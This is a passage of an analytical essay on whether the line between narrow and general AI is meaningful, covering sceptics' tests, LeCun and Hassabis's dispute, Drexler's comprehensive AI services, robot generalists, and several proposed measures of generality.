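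Another practical limit of in-context learning is that it doesn't change the model's weights, so the new skill is lost once the examples leave the input, unless the system saves notes and reads them again. A person who learns a game usually still knows how to play it the next day.

Another defence is that a model trained on nearly every kind of task people perform may seldom need to learn a new one. In the passage Willison quotes, Robin Sloan credits the mechanism and scale of language-model training with the generality he sees in today's models.

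A simple calculation shows both the appeal of this defence and its weakness. Suppose a model completes 90% of familiar tasks and 10% of new ones. If 5% of the tasks it receives are new, it completes

$$0.95\times 90\%+0.05\times 10\%=86\%$$

of them overall. Many users would find that model useful and rarely notice how badly it handles novelty. If 30% of the tasks are new, the figure drops to 66%. Broad training could therefore produce a system that is general for most practical purposes in a stable setting, but much less so where conditions keep changing. Driving illustrates the difficulty. Chollet cited evidence in 2019 that 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive by straightforward supervised learning.

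### What would count against the sceptics

Chollet said in 2019 that deep learning might generalize well, but that high skill alone could not prove it. Researchers would have to measure how efficiently a system used its prior knowledge and data on tasks its developers had not anticipated. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would therefore be a system that learns a wide range of unfamiliar tasks as well as people do, with no more experience and no large advantage in relevant knowledge.

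Astra produced part of that evidence on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. It used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Its overall score was much lower with a neutral harness (a harness is the software that connects a model to a test). Astra's performance is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2019 comparison of deep-learning models to lookup tables. But it does not show how much relevant knowledge Astra already had, and ARC Prize cautioned that closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the open-ended real world.

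Marcus and Miles Brundage published a more concrete test on 30 December 2024, a list of ten tasks reproduced in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Three others require a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Success at those three would be impressive, but failure would be little evidence that an AI lacks general intelligence, because almost every human would fail too.

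Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop a separate definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. He published the tasks 20 months before Astra's release, so he did not write them in response to it. But the criticism has some merit, because a model could meet one standard and fail the other. He should say in advance which standard would change his mind.

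The sceptics' examples have changed. In the GPT-3 era they could point to failures in basic arithmetic, but OpenAI now reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems. Sceptics can legitimately cite new failures as long as they keep the same standard. Marcus has consistently asked for flexibility and reliability comparable to a person's, but without a threshold he could cite any remaining error as proof that a system falls short.

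Isolated failures do not rule out general intelligence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, is confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra cannot, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*. He may well be right, but people have blind spots too. Chollet notes that they struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers and are effectively unable to solve navigation puzzles in four dimensions.

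Mitchell's argument is harder to test because she treats how to measure progress towards general AI as an open question and predicts no specific failure that a new model could overcome. It works best as a warning against inferring general intelligence from many skills.

Chollet's approach requires new tests as systems improve, because developers can train for a test once they know what it contains. Replacing a test therefore does not necessarily change the standard for general intelligence. But sceptics who accept his definition should give credit when a system learns unfamiliar tasks efficiently. ARC Prize did so with Astra, calling it "meaningful progress towards generalisation" while declining to call it AGI.

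## The case that there was never a single line

On some views of intelligence, "narrow or general?" is a poor question to ask about a single machine. Yann LeCun denies that even people have general intelligence. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that a collection of AI services could be general even if no single agent in it was. The roboticist Matthew Mason pictures robots and animals as covering different regions of a space of tasks. Most defenders and sceptics of current AI, by contrast, treat general intelligence as something a single system can have, though they disagree about which systems have it.

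### Whether people are general

LeCun made his case on a podcast in late 2025, as he was leaving Meta. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is specialised. One of his examples was chess, where strong play requires searching a huge tree of moves and replies, and people don't have enough memory to do that well. He also cited Moravec's paradox, pointing out that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can.

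Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied in December that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. On chess, he was more impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

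The appeal to Turing machines doesn't help Hassabis much. A cheap programmable calculator is an approximate Turing machine too, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Practical limits also matter. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second. A person following its instructions with pencil and paper, working without sleep at one position a minute, would need 694 days to reproduce one second of its work.

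Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis along these lines in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people can neither act intelligently in every computable environment nor adapt to every computable task. With finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and they seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their blind spots.

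Any brain or computer can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. A picture of 10 × 10 black or white pixels can take $2^{100}$ forms, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. Storing a rule that sorted those pictures into two classes at random would take one bit per picture, which is far more memory than any brain or computer has. But nobody wants to learn such a rule, so failing to learn one is hardly a sign of narrowness.

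Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since a program that beats him is not particularly difficult to write. This shows that human skill is limited, but skill is separate from breadth. Their example of echolocation is more relevant to breadth because people hardly do it at all, although some blind people learn a rudimentary form by clicking their tongues.

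Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is his best argument. Goldfeder and colleagues say people adapt well within the range of tasks they evolved to handle, but that range would have to include calculus, programming and flying a 747. If it does, people who are "specialised" in this sense are still largely what others mean by general.

The two men disagreed less about current AI. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 both doubted that large language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI.

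### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to drop AGI as its goal. They argue that a useful definition must be consistent, describe something feasible and let researchers measure progress. They reject universal intelligence because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They reject definitions based on human abilities because those abilities aren't general. They fault the definition in OpenAI's charter because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks.

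Their proposed replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the capacity to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. The proposal resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, but they reject his view that human intelligence should be the benchmark.

Their charge of inconsistency depends on a very strict reading of "general". A general hospital doesn't treat every illness, but people still understand the name. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they set the goal of a whole field, and that imitating people is too limited a goal. This is a reasonable argument for changing the goal, but it doesn't make human breadth a meaningless standard.

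Their replacement also draws a line, and a higher one. A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would qualify as general AI under any definition that counts the ability to learn. It is also unclear which tasks beyond human reach count as useful, because the paper doesn't define "utility". Learning speed is a doubtful measure by itself, because a system could complete thousands of hours of simulated practice in an afternoon. Chollet's formula would count all that practice as experience. Goldfeder and colleagues partly address this by also mentioning efficiency under realistic resource limits.

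### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Part of their case for specialisation rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. According to these theorems, if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen. For yes-or-no questions, that average is no better than a coin toss.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible sequences of results. The table compares two methods, one that always guesses "tasty" and one that guesses "tasty" on the first day and then repeats the previous day's result.

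| History | Wrong guesses, always "tasty" | Wrong guesses, same as yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

The methods fail on different histories, but each makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three histories, two mistakes on three, and three mistakes on one. The same is true of all 128 possible methods, even those that always predict that the pattern so far will break.

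The tie depends on treating all eight histories as equally likely. Suppose instead that the cook usually sticks to a recipe, so that each day has a 90% chance of matching the day before, and that the first day is a coin toss. Repeating yesterday's result now produces an average of

$$0.5+0.1+0.1=0.7$$

wrong guesses, while always guessing "tasty" still produces 1.5. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that the equal weighting amounts to an assumption that learning is impossible, since past mornings then carry no information about future ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that general intelligence would be essentially futile in such a world, contrary to experience.

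In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that he used the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and was not advocating it as a description of the real world. He adds that showing the real world is uneven doesn't by itself justify any particular method. For example, if the cook alternated between two recipes, repeating yesterday's result would be a terrible strategy. A learner needs a bias, meaning a built-in preference for some patterns over others, and that bias has to suit the world.

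*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that one bias can suit many domains because real data from very different sources are all fairly simple. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most one in 512 random bit strings can be shortened by ten bits or more, whereas real datasets compress a great deal.

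To test the idea, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, rearranged them as images, and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks found compact rules that fitted the data, even though the tables had no spatial structure to exploit. The researchers could guarantee mathematically that much of the networks' accuracy would carry over to new cases. They also found that GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences, as did untrained language models with random weights. These results support using one learning method in many domains, but they don't show that one trained network can master all those domains at once.

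Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share shrinks towards zero. That rules out mastering everything, but a finite set of tasks may have a lot in common. Suppose ten tasks share skills that take 90 units of training, and each task needs another 10 units of its own. Ten specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while one generalist would need 190. A specialist that could use all 190 units on a single task might still do that task better.

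This is why they doubt that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a dedicated protein-folding system such as AlphaFold. But they make an exception for a broad system that sends each task to the right specialised part.

### Drexler's comprehensive services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) bases an account of general AI on that arrangement, which he calls comprehensive AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry and still only translate text.

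A fixed catalogue of services, however long, would leave gaps. Drexler answers that some services build other services. He argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. He pictures services as tiles over a space of tasks. When a request falls between the tiles, a slower and more expensive development service makes a new tile to cover it.

Suppose a grocer wants software that predicts when lettuce will spoil. One service turns the request into a specification, and another looks for an existing service that fits. If there is none, a development service chooses a network design, collects data and trains a new model, which a testing service checks. The grocer gets a lettuce predictor that cannot modify itself or build anything.

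To find the right service, Drexler suggests representing both requests and services as vectors, or lists of numbers, and choosing the service whose vector points most nearly in the same direction. In a toy version with two numbers, a request at (0.8, 0.6) and a service at (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of

$$0.8\times0.6+0.6\times0.8=0.96$$

out of a maximum of 1. A service at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, and the retailer Alibaba already matched customers to billions of products in this way.

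Drexler concludes that such a collection, if it could keep extending itself, would be general artificial intelligence without being a single agent. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, he said that "comprehensive", the C in CAIS, corresponds to "general", the G in AGI. The system would produce agents, among other things, but would not need one at its centre.

One objection is that something has to coordinate these services, and anything that can coordinate every kind of task must itself be a general agent. Drexler replies that coordination is one more service. Managing a chemical plant requires some knowledge of chemistry, finance and engineering, but it overlaps only slightly with the work of the chemists, accountants and engineers. He also expects senior human decision-makers to keep strategic choices for themselves, since a system that can make excellent decisions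 could instead suggest excellent options to them.

The reply is more convincing about agency than about generality. A coordinator that handles one request and then stops is still an agent in the loose sense, but it needs no lasting goals. That difference matters for proposals that would regulate agents more strictly than tools. But matching vectors is enough only when a request fits a single service. Someone has to break an unfamiliar project into parts, put them in order and notice when one goes wrong. A building contractor can do this without being able to wire a house, but must know that the wiring goes in before the plaster and recognise a bad job. Doing this in every field takes very broad understanding.

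Whether the coordinator is general AI then depends on whether its services count as part of it. It could do nearly all human tasks with them, but might be unable to do most without them. Drexler's example of specialisation inside a network makes the boundary even harder to draw. One system worked as a single translator, but inside it a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which had specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles.

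Developments since 2019 fit poorly with part of Drexler's account. He wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default" and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. He also thought it would be surprising if one network design proved best for proposing Go moves, recognising faces and translating English into French. Broad models can be useful without one design being best at all three, and Goldblum and colleagues note that one design, the transformer, now handles a wide variety of tasks. A chat model that operates a robot by calling motor-control functions is both the system's coordinator and its most general component, much as the objection implied. Such a system still fits Drexler's account in one respect, because a specialised service moves the arm.

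Drexler warned that services could still help people build dangerous agents. He said researchers needed to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in the collection of services as a whole.

### Mason's space of tasks

The same question came up in a debate about robots at IROS 2026, a major robotics conference. The moderators, Ken Goldberg and Andrea Bajcsy, described generalist robots as able to do everything humans can and specialists as able to do specific tasks reliably and quickly. Specialists already work in factories and warehouses, but generalists of that kind don't exist yet.

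Mason (2026), in *Should robots be generalists or specialists?*, recounts the three-minute case he made for specialists. He imagines a universe of every task anyone might ask a robot to do. A welding robot covers a small region of it, and a machine equivalent to a human covers a large one. Octopuses and humans cover overlapping regions, but each can do things the other can't. Mason argues that insisting all robots be generalists is like insisting all animals be human.

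The animal comparison doesn't settle the question, because people will buy specialist robots only if they are better or cheaper for some job, and ants did not evolve to meet human demand. Mason's kitchen example addresses that demand directly. The cook is a generalist who can wash dishes and boil rice, yet still owns a dishwasher and a rice cooker. A human-equivalent robot might well use both machines for the same reasons. Mason concludes that some robots should be generalists and that the right mix depends on the application.

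He also compares robotics to astronomy. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and from the 1960s onwards roboticists learned that robots need not resemble people, so he argues that returning to building only humanoids would be a step backwards. But Copernicus corrected a factual mistake, while a robot's shape is a design choice. Builders might prefer humanoids because stairs, doors and tools are made for human bodies.

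Georgia Chalvatzaki, Katerina Fragkiadaki, Philipp Wu and Huazhe Xu argued the other side. Mason's account, published on 13 October, doesn't give their arguments, and he wrote that a video was to come. Bram Vanderborght, a roboticist in Brussels who was on neither team, describes the attraction of generalists in an opinion piece about his household machines. His robot vacuum can't climb to the next floor and misses any room whose door he forgot to open. His window-cleaning robot can't move from one window to the next. Each does its job well, but he has to do the small tasks in between, and a humanoid might do those too.

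Mason's picture also shows why a single scale from narrow to general is hard to construct. If one machine can do everything another can and more, it is more general. But if one robot can weld, paint and sort parcels, while another can cook and clean, the ranking depends on how tasks are counted. The first robot can do more tasks, but the second might rank as more general if tasks were weighted by the hours households spend on them. Anyone who grades generality by degrees, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do, has to decide which tasks count and how much. Definitions of AGI partly settle which tasks count by specifying the cognitive tasks that people can do.

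The size of each region also depends on the level of skill required, as in "Levels of AGI". A parcel-sorting robot's region seems to lie inside the human one if the task is just to sort parcels, but not if it is to sort a thousand an hour all night without a mistake.

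## Ways of measuring generality, and whether they agree

To rank a welding robot, a chatbot and a person by generality, researchers have to decide which tasks count, how well a system must do them, and whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. They have made these choices very differently. The resulting measures all classify AlphaGo as narrow, but they can rank two broader systems in different orders. Most give little or no credit for controlling a robot's movements.

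### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The most inclusive measure covers every task that a computer could simulate. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as a definition that would apply to people, animals and machines alike. They imagine an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Its intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

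- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly its policy.
- $\mu$ is one environment, such as a game of noughts and crosses.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 unit of reward in total.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
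- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so the simpler environment counts 1,024 times as much.

As with Chollet's measure, nobody can compute the exact score, because no general method finds the shortest program. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those may run for years, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. In addition, the weights depend on the programming language, since an environment with a short description in one language may need a longer one in another.

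Hutter had already described AIXI, an ideal agent that would get the highest possible score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that AIXI is itself uncomputable and treat it as a theoretical benchmark rather than a design engineers could build.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Goldblum and colleagues' finding that real data are fairly simple gives some reason to prefer learners that favour simple patterns, but it doesn't show that simple tasks matter more. An agent could get a respectable score by solving many tiny puzzles and still be useless in a hospital.

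The formula doesn't require physical action. A robot's surroundings count only as more environments to simulate, and a realistic kitchen would take such a long program to simulate that it would be given almost no weight.

### Columns and levels

"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, replaces the infinite sum with a table. It has one column for narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and one for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows are five levels of performance, plus a level 0 for systems that are not AI.

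| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None at the time |
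| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None at the time |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None at the time |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None at the time |

The same model can be rated as both general and narrow AI. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of 2023 as emerging general AI, but rated the best of them as competent narrow AI for a subset of tasks, such as writing short essays.

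A system that has many unrelated skills but cannot learn new ones fits neither of the two columns. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* adds a "broad" column between them for systems that handle diverse, complex tasks across several domains.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the choice between narrow and general with five degrees of generality, above a null level for systems that can do nothing in any domain. They also rate four real systems.

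| Degree | What the agent can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 Single speciality | Master one task, with no carry-over even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 Task domain mastery | Master a set of closely related tasks | A Waymo driverless car |
| G.3 Multiple task domain mastery | Work across domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
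| G.4 Majority task domain mastery | Work across most human cognitive domains | None of the four |
| G.5 Fully general | Do the entire range of human cognitive tasks | None of the four |

This scale describes Waymo better than a choice between narrow and general, because driving involves many related tasks. But the middle of the scale is coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same degree of generality on it, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more capable. The scale also sets no numerical standard for success, and whether a system has reached "most" domains depends on how an evaluator divides them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that researchers still need to develop consistent measurements.

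They rate an agent's power to change its surroundings separately, under "efficacy". Waymo gets a lower generality rating than Claude but a higher efficacy rating, because it acts directly on the physical world. Driving can therefore count as a domain, but the two highest degrees of generality refer only to cognitive tasks.

Percentile levels also require data on how people perform on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on "Levels of AGI", finds that existing measures lack robust comparisons with people and miss parts of human cognition. It proposes a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

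### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems in ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

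| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The domains divide into narrower abilities, which people can grade by hand using example questions. To test memory storage, an evaluator might ask a model to summarise the ending of a novel draft it read the day before. Neither model earned any points for memory storage. Most of GPT-5's progress came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing, which together added 19 points.

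GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its score of 57% should not be used as an estimate for GPT-6 Astra. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which they compare to amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They describe how developers can work around such gaps by using a very long input in place of lasting memory, or a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality.

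*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) takes the opposite view of tools, comparing a tool-using model tested without its tools to a literate person forbidden to write. Both positions are reasonable, since a buyer wants to know what the model can do with its tools, while a researcher looking for missing abilities has to take them away.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition excludes autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether a model may rely on a person to prompt it. A model could therefore score 100% without being able to run a project alone.

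Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) offers an illustrative set that gives reasoning 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, memory storage 7% and speed 6%. Applying the full set to the same published domain scores raises GPT-4's overall score from 27% to 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to 64%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to letting strong domains offset weak ones. He uses a family of averages,

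$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains and $p$ controls how much low scores matter. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of all the scores multiplied together. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

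By that standard both GPT-4 and GPT-5 score 0, because neither can store long-term memories. Fourati reports 16 for GPT-5 because he replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks. This figure depends heavily on the floor. With the published domain scores, a floor of one thousandth would give about 31, and a floor of one billionth about 8. His preferred summary averages the results for $p$ between −1 and 1, and gives 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5.

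Fourati cites GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, as support for the 24. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. But the two scales aren't linked, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

His basic complaint is still fair, since excellent mathematical ability doesn't make up for amnesia. But multiplying scores goes too far in the other direction. A deaf adult who communicates in sign language could score 0 in the auditory domain, and therefore 0 overall, despite plainly having general intelligence. Dividing the domains more finely would produce zeros for nearly everyone.

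### Whether a body counts

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), their list omits six physical or sensory domains found in the model of human abilities it is based on. Their visual questions include one about which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, but none of their tests requires a system to physically close one.

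Learning to control a humanoid robot would therefore not directly raise a frontier model's score on this measure. It might raise the score indirectly if the training also improved the model's spatial reasoning.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the opposite choice. Its generality score is

$$G=0.5\,\bar g_{\text{cognitive}}+0.5\,g_{\text{sensorimotor}}$$

where the first term averages quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, and the second covers perception and movement. A chatbot with perfect reasoning and no ability to act in the physical world would score 50%. So would a machine that moved perfectly and couldn't reason.

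These choices affect the argument that the line is disappearing. People who cite robot control as evidence of growing generality need a measure that counts it, such as the LAPITHS score. They cannot also cite a rising ten-domain score as though it measured the same thing.

### Two invented systems

Suppose system A scores 10 out of 100 in each of ten domains, while system B scores 100 in one and 0 in the other nine. Neither is close to general AI, but which is more general depends on the measure.

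| Measure | A | B | More general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, as in the ten-domain score | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Mean with the weights from *From Checklists to Clusters* | 10 | 6 to 14 | Depends on B's domain |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 0 | A |
| Domains with a score of at least 10 | 10 | 1 | A |
| Domains with a score of at least 50 | 0 | 1 | B |

The last two rows apply the definition of breadth in "Levels of AGI", which counts the tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard. Raising the standard from 10 to 50 reverses the ranking. B is narrow at both standards because one domain is not a wide range of tasks.

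Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's degrees depend even more on the standard for success. B has mastered one domain, which puts it at G.1 or G.2. If a score of 10 doesn't count as success, A has mastered nothing and falls below B. If it does count and the ten domains cover all human cognitive tasks, A reaches G.5, the highest degree.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives no fixed answer either. Suppose each domain is a group of environments, and the groups' weights add up to 1. A scores 10 whatever the weights are. B scores 30 if its domain has 30% of the weight, but only 5 if it has 5%. Because the formula gives simpler environments more weight, B would win if its speciality consisted of simple environments.

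Chollet's definition can't rank them from these scores at all, because it depends on how efficiently each system learned its skills.

B would be more useful for most everyday purposes, since it does one job perfectly while A fails at almost everything, but that doesn't make B more general. The difference in breadth shows up in the geometric mean but not in the arithmetic mean, though a full profile of ten scores would show it without any formula.

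### Whether one ability underlies the scores

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a pattern of correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying factor, which he called *g*, explained the pattern.

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could account for such correlations. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. Suppose there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The first component then explains

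$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

of the variance, a standard measure of how much scores differ. For five unrelated tests the figure is 20%, and for five perfectly correlated tests it is 100%. In human test batteries it is typically 40–60%.

Krakauer applied the method to language models, treating each model as a test-taker. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, mainly from developers' reports and Epoch AI's benchmark database. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. When he shuffled the scores 10,000 times to break any connection between tests, the shuffled scores almost never produced a component that strong.

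Krakauer also cites an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), which found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They concluded that the factor fits "achievement" better than intelligence, because they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. This is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it.

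Part of Krakauer's 90% reflects progress over time. Newer models are usually better at everything, which makes any two tests correlate. Release dates alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each test. After he removed this trend, the average correlation was 0.71 and the first component still explained 77%, so a general factor remained, though a weaker one.

Differences in model size are harder to remove. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found strong correlations between AI capabilities and the computation used in pretraining. A developer with a larger budget can improve performance on every test at once, so the factor may largely reflect how much developers spent rather than a particular reasoning ability inside the models. A fairer test would compare models of similar size, trained with similar amounts of computation.

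The models are also trained on much of the same internet text, and developers tune each new one to outscore its predecessors on the same well-known benchmarks. Human test-takers share some schooling too, but they aren't designed to beat earlier scores on particular tests.

Even a strong factor doesn't prove that one ability causes the correlations. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered another explanation in 1916, which a simple example illustrates. Suppose models have 100 independent skills, and each test draws equally on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. Twelve such tests would give a first component that explained

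$$\frac{1+11\times0.6}{12}\approx63\%$$

of the variance. That is close to Ilić and Gignac's result, although this imaginary world contains no general ability at all.

Krakauer argues that the general factor weakened as developers began to specialise their models. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released over the next six months. But each figure comes from only seven models, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the drop.

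He also finds signs of trade-offs between skills. After he subtracted the general component, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of that average is a product of the arithmetic. When five tests contribute almost equally to the component, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to nearly zero, so being above the model's general level on one test means being below it on others. This forces the average correlation to about

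$$-\frac{1}{5-1}=-0.25$$

whatever the models are like. The pattern of pairs is more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still rose together, as did school arithmetic and programming, which suggests at least two groups of skills beneath the general factor.

None of the five core tests involves a robot, so the 90% figure is not evidence about whether a model that is good at mathematics will also be good at folding laundry. Factor analysis also misses weaknesses that every model shares. If all models score 0 on long-term memory storage, the scores don't vary, so the test can't correlate with any other test and drops out of the analysis.

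### Generality apart from capability

A general factor describes how scores vary across a group of systems. If ten models scored 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 out of 100, each getting the same score on every test, the first component would explain 100% of the variance, even though the best model would score only 10 on each test. A high percentage of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that any particular model is general.

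José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues developed a measure for individual systems that separates generality from capability. They record how often a system succeeds at tasks of each level of difficulty. Capability is how much the system can do in total, while generality is how completely it covers the easier tasks before its successes run out. A perfectly general system succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, even if that level is low.

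Suppose the two invented systems, A and B, face tasks whose difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in every domain. A solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none above it, so the tasks it solves have an average difficulty of 5. B solves one task in ten at every level of difficulty, so its average is 50. Both solve a tenth of all tasks and so have the same low capability, but A is perfectly general and B is much less general.

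This depends on which tasks A solves. If A solved a random tenth of the tasks in each domain, regardless of difficulty, it would succeed one time in ten at every level of difficulty, just as B does. The measure would then rate both as equally lacking in generality, even though A solves tasks in ten domains and B in only one. It detects failures on easy tasks, whether or not those failures are concentrated in particular domains.

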